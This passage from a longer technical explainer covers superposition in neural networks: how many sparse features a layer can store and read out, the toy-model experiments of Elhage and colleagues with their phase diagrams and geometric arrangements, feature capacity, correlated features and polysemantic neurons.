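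Random choice is enough to find such directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a short proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Each direction is a list of m entries, each randomly set to +1/√m or −1/√m, so every direction has length one. The dot product of two directions is an average of m random signs, which mostly cancel, so it is typically about 1/√m in size. The chance that its size exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2), which shrinks so quickly as m grows that its sum over all pairs of directions stays small.

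By this formula, a million randomly chosen directions in about 6,400 dimensions have a 99 percent chance of all having pairwise dot products below 0.1. A billion directions need about 9,200 dimensions, so a thousand times as many features require less than 50 percent more dimensions.

But interference from several active features can add up, so a reading can be poor even when the overlap between each pair is small. If k features are active, each with a value of at most 1, the total interference in one reading can approach k × μ. With 100 active features and overlaps of up to 0.1, the interference could be ten times as large as the signal.

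### How many active features a layer can handle

The width a layer needs therefore depends on k, and how strongly it does so depends on the readout.

Compressed sensing allows a powerful readout called sparse optimization. It takes all the lists of feature values that would produce exactly the activations h and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For suitable directions, such as random ones, this recovers the features exactly for every input with at most k active features, and requires a width of only about k log(n/k). Like the way we identified Korean and HTML from (2, 1, 1, 0), this method uses all the activations together and relies on few features being active.

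Garg and colleagues studied the case where the readout must be a single linear map, which applies the same weights to every input. They required every reading to be within a tolerance ε of the true value for every combination of k active features. A width of about k² log n is enough, because random directions can keep every overlap below ε/k, so the total interference stays below ε.

They also proved that no linear map can do much better. If the layer is much narrower than this, some feature's readout must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so when only k of the features with that sign are active, they interfere with the readout by more than ε. The proof also covers codes in which a feature is read along a different direction from the one that represents it. For features that are either present or absent, the bound also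 holds if a bias and a ReLU follow the linear map.

The bound of Garg and colleagues requires correct readings on all combinations of features, including the rare ones. It therefore doesn't conflict with the case of two features in one dimension, where a ReLU helped because inputs with both features were rare.

The layer can be considerably narrower if the readout is allowed to fail on a few combinations of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a fixed set of k active features and random directions chosen independently of it. Some overlaps between directions are positive and others negative, so most of the interference cancels, and a width of about k log n is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* reaches a similar conclusion for features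 that are either present or absent and are read out with a ReLU. With suitable directions, a layer of m neurons can handle up to about m/log n active features if they are random, but only about √m if the readout has to work for every combination.

The published formulas make it possible to compare the two requirements. If every reading must be within 0.5 of the true value, with a 1 percent chance of failure, these widths are sufficient:

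- for every combination: m = 8k² × (2 ln n + 4.6)
- for a typical combination: m = 8k × ln(200n)

| Active features (k) | All features (n) | Width for every combination | Width for a typical combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 26,000 | 1,500 |
| 300 | 34 million | 28 million | 54,000 |

The second row uses figures from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder learned about 34 million directions, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. These are rough guides to n and k, since about 65 percent of the directions never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. With this many active features, the guarantee for every combination requires nearly as many neurons as features, so sharing would save almost no neurons.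 The guarantee for typical combinations requires about one neuron per 600 features.

These results show that good codes exist when the directions can be chosen freely. Whether training finds such codes is a question for experiments. The result for typical combinations also assumes that which features are active together is unrelated to their directions. In a real network, features that often occur together may have similar directions, so their interference may not cancel.

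Sparse optimization also requires the feature directions, which nobody knows for a trained language model. It usually works by making a guess and correcting it many times. A single layer can't do that, although Vompa cites a proof that a transformer can carry out such procedures over several layers. The standard sparse autoencoder reads features with only one linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so Vompa suggests that language models may pack features more densely than these autoencoders can read.

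A feature can be readable from a layer without the network using it. An exponential number of features may be readable, but as Garg and colleagues point out, each neuron in the next layer computes only one weighted sum. If that layer has 1,000 neurons, it can read out at most 1,000 features individually, however many are available. To use more features than that, its neurons have to do more than read out one feature each.

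## Toy networks of 2022 that share dimensions when features are sparse

Training might not find a good code for six features in four neurons, even though one is easy to write by hand. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such codes, using networks small enough that they could read every feature direction off the weights.

### The artificial data and the model

"Toy Models of Superposition" uses synthetic data with three properties expected of real features: they are rare, they outnumber the network's hidden dimensions, and some matter more than others. An input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise uniformly random between 0 and 1. The features are independent, and in most of the experiments they all have the same S. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how heavily errors on it count.

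The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then reproduce the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column per feature. Column wᵢ is the direction of feature i, so h is the same sum of feature directions as before. Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, which means that the network reads each feature along the direction that represents it. For feature i, the output is

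x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where |wᵢ| is the length of wᵢ and the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the weighted squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² averaged over inputs. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, identical except that it has no ReLU.

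No nonlinearity acts on h, so the middle layer has no privileged basis, and its m coordinates are not neurons in the strict sense. The output units do have a ReLU, but each is trained to reproduce a single feature. This model can therefore demonstrate superposition but not polysemantic neurons. To demonstrate those, Elhage and colleagues trained other networks with a ReLU in the middle layer.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

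The first experiment used 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last counted about a thousandth as much as the first.

Elhage and colleagues used two numbers to describe how a network represents each feature. The first is the length of the feature's direction, which is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The second measures whether the feature shares its dimension with others. To calculate it, they projected the directions of all the other features onto the feature's own direction and added up the squares. The total is zero if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others.

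The linear model represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it began to represent more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, while the most important ones still had dimensions of their own. At first the overlapping features formed pairs with exactly opposite directions. At high sparsity all the features overlapped, in more complicated arrangements. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

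An even smaller model had five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. At S = 0.8, it represented four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At S = 0.9, it represented all five features, with their directions forming a pentagon.

### Why the ReLU makes sharing worthwhile

The reason becomes clear if we sort inputs by how many features are active. With p = 1 − S, the loss is

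L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ,

where Lₖ adds up the loss over every choice of k active features. When p is small, the higher powers of p make the terms with several active features negligible. L₀ is the loss on an empty input and only penalizes positive biases, so L₁ decides how the network arranges its features.

How small p must be depends on n. With 20 features and p = 0.1, only 31 percent of inputs with at least one feature have exactly one. The share rises to 91 percent at p = 0.01 and 99 percent at p = 0.001.

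If the active feature has the value 1, its contributions to L₁ come to

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. (The full version averages over values from 0 to 1.) Elhage and colleagues call the first sum feature benefit, because it shrinks when the network represents a feature well. The second sum is interference.

The linear model's loss has the same two parts without the ReLU:

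Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)².

The linear model's loss squares the interference, so a negative overlap adds as much loss as a positive one. For example, a network might have one dimension, no bias and two features of importance 1. If it drops one feature, the loss is 1. If it gives them the directions 1 and −1, both features have full length, but each interferes with the other, and the loss is 2. Elhage and colleagues point out that a linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

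With the ReLU, dropping one feature still adds 1 to the loss. Storing two features in opposite directions adds nothing when only one of them is active, because the ReLU sets the other's negative output to zero. The same is true of any negative overlap between features.

Positive overlap causes false readings, but a negative bias can remove small ones. If two directions overlap by 0.2 and the bias is −0.2, the total for the absent feature is at most zero. But the bias also lowers the feature's reading when it is present. Longer directions can partly make up for this, although they also increase the overlap.

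*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the loss when exactly one feature is active, which can be used to quantify this compromise. For a pentagon, the loss is lowest when the squared length of each direction is about 1.37 and the bias is about −0.28. Neighboring directions then overlap by 0.42, but the bias reduces the false reading from a fully active neighbor to 0.14. A true value of 1 gives a reading of 1.09, a value of 0.5 gives 0.40, and anything below about 0.2 reads as zero.

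For six equally important features in two dimensions, the formula gives these losses:

| Arrangement | Features represented | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions at right angles | 2 | 0.222 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 |

When only one feature is active at a time, representing all six features with some interference is better than dropping any of them. This ranking can change when features are active together more often. In the experiment with five features, for example, training gave opposite pairs at S = 0.8 and a pentagon only at S = 0.9.

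The benefit doesn't require a ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, studied a close variant with no bias, feature values that can be negative, and an output function that raises each total to an odd power, such as the cube. They compared the lowest loss the network can reach with the loss from always outputting zero. They proved that the reduction is at most proportional to p × m in a linear model, or in any model without overlapping directions. With the cube, overlapping directions and more than m³ features, it is proportional to p × m³, provided that p is below about 1/m³. For ten dimensions, this reduction is a hundred times larger, apart from constants that the proof doesn't determine. These results are for the best possible weights, which training might not find.

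### Two features in one dimension

In the experiment with 20 features, every change in sparsity affected many features at once. To isolate how a model represents one extra feature, Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the importance of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

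The resulting map, which they call a phase diagram, has three regions:

- **Dropped.** The extra feature is less important than the other and both are active often, so the network represents only the other one.
- **Own dimension.** The extra feature is the more important of the two and both are active often, so it takes the dimension and the network drops the other.
- **Shared.** Both features are rare enough that the network represents them in opposite directions.

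A short calculation gives roughly the same boundaries. Let I be the importance of the extra feature. If the network drops it and always outputs its average value, the loss is the feature's variance times its importance, I(p/3 − p²/4). If the two features have the directions 1 and −1 and no bias, errors occur only when both are active, and each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value is 1/6 on average, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better than dropping the extra feature when

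p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

When the features are equally important, the threshold is p = 0.57. If the extra feature is only a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 0.16, because sharing a dimension can cause errors on an important feature in order to represent an unimportant one. By symmetry, the threshold is also 0.16 when the extra feature is ten times as important, but the alternative to sharing is then to drop the other feature.

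At such a boundary, the losses of two arrangements cross, so the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other instead of shifting gradually. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change in physics, such as water freezing.

*Toy Models of Superposition* included a similar diagram for three features in two dimensions. The theoretical version compared four arrangements, in which the network either drops one feature or puts two of them in an opposite pair and gives the third its own dimension. It left out the triangle, in which all three features share the plane equally, although triangles appeared in the paper's larger experiments.

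### McGrath's correction and the replications

In a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind showed that the diagram for two features was incomplete. He solved the loss exactly for a version of the model without biases. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each, instead of opposite. The network then outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2 for both features. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime because the network cannot distinguish the two features and recovers only their average. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realized this was possible without correlated features.

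Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, calculated where the change happens for two equally important features. Equal weights give the lower loss when S is below about 0.418, which means each feature is active more than about 58 percent of the time. Above that value, opposite weights are better. Dropping one feature is never the best choice in this model.

That last result depends on the network having no bias. With a bias, the network can output a dropped feature's average value instead of zero. The loss from dropping one of two equally important features then equals the loss from averaging them. McGrath's regime changes the diagram only where features are common, so the conclusion about rare features still holds.

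McGrath's solution also showed that the best weights can change smoothly within a region, which explains why the area where the three regions meet looked blurred in the experiments. In the same solution, the loss has two separate minima for some settings, so training can end up in the worse one.

Several other researchers reproduced parts of the work. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots for the basic results and the geometric arrangements, "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn each independently replicated the basic results. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the basic results and the phase diagrams, but found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, which suggests that their exact boundaries are specific to the ReLU. The replications make a programming error very unlikely, but they don't show whether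 large networks behave the same way.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues studied the arrangements by training models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To estimate how many features each model represented, they added up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, since each represented feature contributes about 1. They then divided 30 by this total to get the number of dimensions per represented feature.

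As features became rarer, the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 at first and then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, rather than falling steadily. At 1/2, the 30 dimensions held about 60 features in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

Geometry may explain the long stop at 1/2. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlap with one another, and m opposite pairs reach this limit. A network with up to 2m features can therefore represent them so that each is exactly readable when it is the only one active. With more features, some directions must overlap positively, which leads to false readings or negative biases.

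The average of 1/2 hid some variety. Elhage and colleagues also calculated what fraction of a dimension each individual feature has to itself, and these fractions clustered at a few values. Each value corresponds to a regular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Overlap of two directions of length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
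| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 or −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | positive for some pairs, negative for others |

(A square antiprism is two parallel squares, one of them twisted by 45 degrees.)

Most of these shapes are known solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another would spread out over a sphere. The similarity arises because feature benefit is constant when every represented feature has a direction of length one and the biases are zero, so training can lower the loss only by reducing interference. Training then amounts to spreading out points that repel one another on a sphere, although the force between them differs from the electrical one.

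A 30-dimensional model divides its features into small groups rather than forming one large shape, and each group occupies a few dimensions at right angles to those of the other groups. For example, five points on an ordinary sphere can form a triangle around the equator plus one point at each pole. The triangle's three features share two dimensions, so each has 2/3 of a dimension, and the pair at the poles shares one, so each has 1/2. Features in the trained models clustered at these two values rather than at 3/5, the value if all five shared the three dimensions equally.

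Grouping features also limits interference when several are active. With 400 features and p = 0.01, an input has four active features on average, and few inputs have exactly one. But interference affects a feature in an opposite pair only when its partner is active, which happens with probability 0.01, so the analysis of a single active feature still applies to it on most inputs.

### How general the shapes are

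Elhage and colleagues described the geometry as seeming "too elegant to be true" and thought it was probably due at least in part to their particular model. They expected superposition and the division into monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less certain about the shapes and how the models changed during training. In a later comment, two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, added that the shapes were often cleaner when more features competed for the same dimensions and when training lasted longer.

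In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation for the shapes. They trained 3,200 models with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsity S from 0 to 0.99. The fractions of a dimension that individual features occupy can add up to at most m, the number of dimensions, and in these models they added up to almost exactly m.

Ivanov and colleagues then proved that if the total is exactly m, the features must divide into groups at right angles to one another, with each group spread evenly over its own dimensions. A group is spread evenly if, when we project all its directions onto a line through its dimensions, the squared lengths of the projections add up to the same sum for every such line. For directions of length one, this sum is 1.5 for three directions at 120 degrees to each other, 2 for an opposite pair, and 2.5 for a pentagon.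 All the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found satisfy the evenness condition.

The theorem narrows down the possible arrangements but fixes the shape only when a group has exactly one more feature than dimensions, as triangles and tetrahedra do. It identifies groups by their totals, so thirty opposite pairs count as a single group with a total of 2. Many other ways of spreading 60 directions evenly over 30 dimensions have the same total, and the theorem doesn't explain why training produced pairs. Ivanov and colleagues also observed small departures from the rule at high sparsity, where some features spread over several groups. They have confirmed only in toy models that the fractions add up to m.

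The shapes change with the set-up. Shi and colleagues note that a similar model with a quadratic loss tends to form one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes. Prieto and colleagues found that when features were correlated, the ReLU model arranged their directions in a circle if it had fewer than six dimensions, and in opposite pairs if it had more.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models, the features split into two sets, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width increased, the network represented more features until it represented all of them. At every width, it represented more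 features than it had dimensions.

The width at which every feature gets a direction grows roughly as k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the average number active at once. Compressed sensing gives the same formula for recovering k active features by sparse optimization. Below that width, making the model wider hardly reduces the loss. Above it, doubling the width roughly halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the loss.

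Guo and colleagues predicted these results without relying on regular shapes such as triangles or pentagons. They treated the interference from the represented features as random noise and assumed that the average squared overlap was as small as geometry allows. The predicted losses closely matched those of the trained models. In their account, the regular shapes are specific to small models, where only a few features and dimensions are involved at a time.

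## Which features share and which get room of their own

In most of the toy networks described so far, all features were equally rare and independent. Real features differ in how often they occur and how much they matter, and some, such as "Christmas" and "December", tend to appear together. These properties help determine which features get their own dimension and which share one.

### Measuring a feature's share of a dimension

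Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as other directions overlap with it. A feature that the network drops has a capacity of 0.

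For directions of length one, the numerator is 1, which gives:

- a lone feature: 1 / 1 = 1
- an opposite pair: 1 / (1 + (−1)²) = 1/2
- a triangle: 1 / (1 + (−1/2)² + (−1/2)²) = 2/3

Elhage and colleagues found that features in their toy networks clustered at these fractions of a dimension, a quantity they call feature dimensionality. Shi and colleagues show that the two definitions are equivalent, since multiplying the numerator and denominator of one by |wᵢ|² gives the other.

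If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between its value and a linear readout along its direction. A linear readout could therefore explain only half the variance of two features that shared one dimension.

The capacities can't add up to more than m. Feature i's overlaps with all n features form a vector, (wᵢ·w₁, …, wᵢ·wₙ), and Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between this vector and the i-th axis of n-dimensional space. Each of these vectors is a weighted sum of the m rows of W, so they all lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The squared cosine between an axis and any vector in that subspace is at most the squared length of the projection of the axis's unit vector onto the subspace. Over all n axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

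A triangle reaches this limit, but the directions (1, 0) for Korean and (0.6, 0.8) for HTML do not. Each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.36) = 0.74, so together they use only 1.47 of the two dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues also proved that some arrangement exists for any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m, so geometry limits the total capacity but does not determine how features divide it.

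### Dividing up the dimensions

Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss. When capacity is divided to minimize the loss, moving a little from one feature to another can't reduce the loss further, so a little extra capacity must reduce it by the same amount for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss by more than this all the way up to the limit of 1, and gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

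To calculate these values, Scherlis and colleagues used a network with m neurons and n features that has to compute

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each neuron squares its weighted sum, and the output is a single number, the total of the neurons' activations plus a bias. The features are independent and follow the same distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With the best bias, the average squared error is

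(k − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the second, over all i and j that differ, measures interference. The number k is the kurtosis of the features, which is the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average square. It is high for a feature that is usually near zero and occasionally large. A higher kurtosis gives the first sum more weight, so it makes interference relatively cheap.

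From this formula, they derived how quickly the loss falls as a feature gains capacity. The rate is 2gᵢ², where

gᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2).

The threshold at k = 3 comes from the denominator. If k is above 3, gᵢ falls as the feature gains capacity, so returns diminish and it can be best to divide a dimension among several features. If k is below 3, gᵢ rises with capacity, so it is best to give each feature a full dimension or none. The m most important features then get a dimension each, and the network drops the rest. This allocation also occurs when k is exactly 3.

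For example, take two neurons, five features and k = 11. The capacities add up to 2 if the cutoff for g is 5:

| Importance | g with no capacity | g with a full dimension | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The most important feature stays above the cutoff even with a full dimension, and the least important one never reaches it. The other three share a dimension. If the kurtosis were 3 or less, the features with importance 6 and 3 would each get a dimension, and the other three would get none.

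The less often a feature is active, the higher its kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and zero otherwise, its average square and average fourth power both shrink in proportion to p. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, so it grows by a factor of p/p² = 1/p. If the active values are uniformly distributed around zero, the kurtosis is k = 1.8/p, which is 1.8 for a feature that is always active, 3 at p = 0.6, and 11 at about p = 0.16.

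How sparse a feature must be to pass the threshold therefore depends on how its active values are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, their kurtosis is already 3, so any p below 1 puts the feature past the threshold. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails and a kurtosis of 6, so a feature with that distribution passes even if it is always active. In this model, sparsity leads to sharing only because it raises kurtosis.

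### Does importance decide in other networks?

The exact threshold depends on squared activations, a single output and independent features centered on zero. Scherlis and colleagues also trained their network with the ReLU and with the GELU, a smoother function, and found the same general pattern. The networks dropped unimportant features, gave important ones a dimension each, and had features share dimensions only when they were sparse enough.

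Elhage and colleagues' model behaved differently. It has to reproduce every feature instead of computing one number. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even if it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, so importance does not guarantee a full dimension.

A feature can have a full dimension to itself without having its own neuron. In the quadratic network, rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change the sum of the squared activations, so a feature with a capacity of 1 may be spread over every neuron.

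How much room a feature gets depends on how often it occurs as well as how important it is. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5 percent of inputs, and changed the frequency of one. The other directions moved away from it when it became more common and closer to it when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution was to drop it and arrange the other four as two opposite pairs.

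Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested the idea indirectly, because nobody has a list of a large language model's features ranked by importance. They reasoned that a neuron dominated by one important feature should have a counterpart in other models, while a neuron that mixes many minor features should not. They ran about ten million tokens through pairs of separately trained language models and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. In models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have only about three to five times as many matches. The matched neurons were also more selective in larger models. Untrained networks had few matches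 and no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues can explain both trends with a model in which features compete for neurons and the most important ones get a neuron nearly to themselves. But their explanation assumes that different networks mix different features, and Elhage and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt this. Which features share a neuron depends partly on which features occur together, and that is similar for networks trained on similar data.

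### Features that occur together and features that don't

Suppose two features have to share one dimension, and each is present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise. The table gives the average squared error for three arrangements, all with a ReLU readout and no bias. In the third arrangement, both features have the same direction and a length of 1/√2, so the network returns the average of the two values for both.

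| Arrangement | Never together | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0 | 2p² | 2p |
| One feature dropped | p | p | p |
| Merged into one direction | p | p − p² | 0 |

Features stored in opposite directions cancel out when they are active together, so this arrangement is perfect for features that never occur together and the worst choice for features that always do. Capacity doesn't reflect this difference. It is 1/2 for each feature in either an opposite pair or a merged pair, because the formula squares the overlaps and doesn't account for which features are active together.

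Elhage and colleagues built two kinds of feature set to test how training handles such features. In a correlated set, all the features were active on the same inputs, but their values varied independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

With two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, the partners in each pair ended up at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other. With two anticorrelated pairs, the partners pointed in opposite directions. Two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions behaved like the correlated pairs: directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and almost all the overlap was between the two sets. When only one set is active, there is almost no interference among the active features.

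In a plane, three correlated pairs of features can't each have their own dimension. When the features were rare, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. This made the overlap between partners positive, which does less harm than if they canceled out. As the features became more common, the pairs began to merge at about p = 0.05, and all three had merged by p = 0.25. A merged pair keeps only the sum of its two features, so their difference is lost.

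Features that occur together are best represented at right angles or, failing that, in similar directions, with a single shared direction as the last option. Features that never occur together are natural candidates for opposite directions.

This suggests how Korean text, HTML and the cartoon franchise should share a plane. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is a Korean web page, one in 1,000 is a web page about the cartoon, and one in 100,000 is Korean text about the cartoon. If Korean and HTML have opposite directions, they cancel out on every Korean web page. The squared error on each of those pages is 2, which averages 0.002 over all passages. Pairing HTML with the cartoon gives the same error. If Korean and the cartoon have opposite directions, the average error is only 0.00002. HTML, which occurs with both, should therefore get its own dimension, and Korean and the cartoon should share the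 other, although they are unrelated.

### A neuron for several languages

Activations after a ReLU can't be negative, so one feature can't use a neuron's positive values while another uses its negative values. Two features can still share the neuron if other neurons show which one is present, as in the code for six features in four neurons. This kind of sharing also works best for features that don't occur together.

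A possible example in a language model is a neuron labeled A/neurons/489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues found it while looking for the neuron whose activation best tracked Arabic script, although Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the text that activates it. The tokens whose probability it raises most include Russian and Korean ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are natural candidates for superposition because a text in one language rarely contains another. Other neurons can help identify the language. The direction their sparse autoencoder found for Arabic script has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons.

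The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a brief remark about one neuron and was not tested by changing how often the languages occurred together. The neuron might also represent a single broad feature, such as "not in English". That alternative is less convincing for another neuron in the same model, which responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. These also seem unlikely to occur in the same short passage.

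### When overlap helps

Features may also share dimensions because they are related. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, whose shared space may reflect their order. They contrast these with marine biology and abstract algebra, which can share dimensions because they almost never occur together.

Elhage and colleagues mostly treated overlap as a source of error, to be avoided or filtered out by the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between related features can improve the readings. For the merged pair in the table, each reading is 1 when both features are present, and half of it comes from the other feature. Without the overlap, each reading would be only 1/2.

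Another experiment trained the same kind of ReLU model on real text. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. The words were the features, so their true values were known, but unlike the features in the earlier toy data, they occurred together in realistic patterns.

Interference from other words can help a network reconstruct a word. In one model, the reading for "Christmas" was only about 0.2 when the word appeared alone, although the true value was 1. Interference from other words, such as "December", improved the reading in 81 percent of the test passages that contained "Christmas". The share was the same for "Beatles". Its reading was close to zero when it appeared alone, but in real passages the network explained more than half of its variance. A negative bias and the ReLU limit false readings when a passage contains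 the related words but not "Beatles" itself.

Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, encourages this kind of sharing. To store n words along separate directions of length one, a network needs weights whose squares add up to about n. If it stores only the m patterns that best capture how the words vary together, the squares add up to m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, this makes the sum ten times smaller. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a model with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

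Words in real text vary together in much larger groups than the correlated pairs in the earlier toy data, and a few patterns account for much of the variation. A network can therefore use the overlap between related words and still give each word its own direction. The toy data offered less opportunity for this. The two features in a pair had independent values, so the difference between them carried substantial information, and merging them lost it.

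Filtering by the ReLU still matters. In one model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was good enough for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far. They don't have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates.

Because the network relies on context, it also represents "Beatles" poorly in a passage about something else. Words for which it explained less than 30 percent of the variance still clustered with related words, so a word's sensible position among its neighbors doesn't show that the network represents it accurately.

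A neuron would probably look different depending on why features share it. If the features occur together, it might respond to Christmas, December and snow, which most people would see as a single theme. If they exclude each other, it is more likely to respond to things with no obvious connection, and so to look polysemantic.

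## Neurons that compute with several features at once

Most of the toy networks described so far only stored and reproduced features. A layer of neurons usually also computes new features from old ones. To detect a Korean web page, for example, a network must combine "Korean" with "HTML". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses "representational superposition" for the sharing of dimensions to store features, and "computational superposition" for the sharing of neurons to compute them.

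### A ReLU in the middle layer

The network that stored 20 features in five dimensions had no true neurons in its middle layer, because its only ReLU was at the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network, with a ReLU in the middle layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The first ReLU gives the middle layer a privileged basis, so each coordinate of that layer is a neuron. Each entry of W connects one feature to one neuron. A neuron with a single large weight is monosemantic, and one with several is polysemantic.

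The researchers used ten features and five neurons, and made each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. Networks this small were hard to train well, so for each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became rarer, neurons began to represent a few features each, and then more. At some levels of sparsity, the same network had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

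Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this experiment. Reproducing the input doesn't require a ReLU in the middle layer, and having one there only makes the task harder. If the middle layer has biases, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where the ReLU changes nothing. Even without biases, a network with enough features can produce a similar effect by averaging over them.

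### Computing absolute values

A better test is a task that needs the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers. Two neurons can compute it for one feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

If x is −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. In this experiment, an active feature had a value between −1 and 1, and the network had separate input and output weights. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used exactly this solution, with two neurons for each feature.

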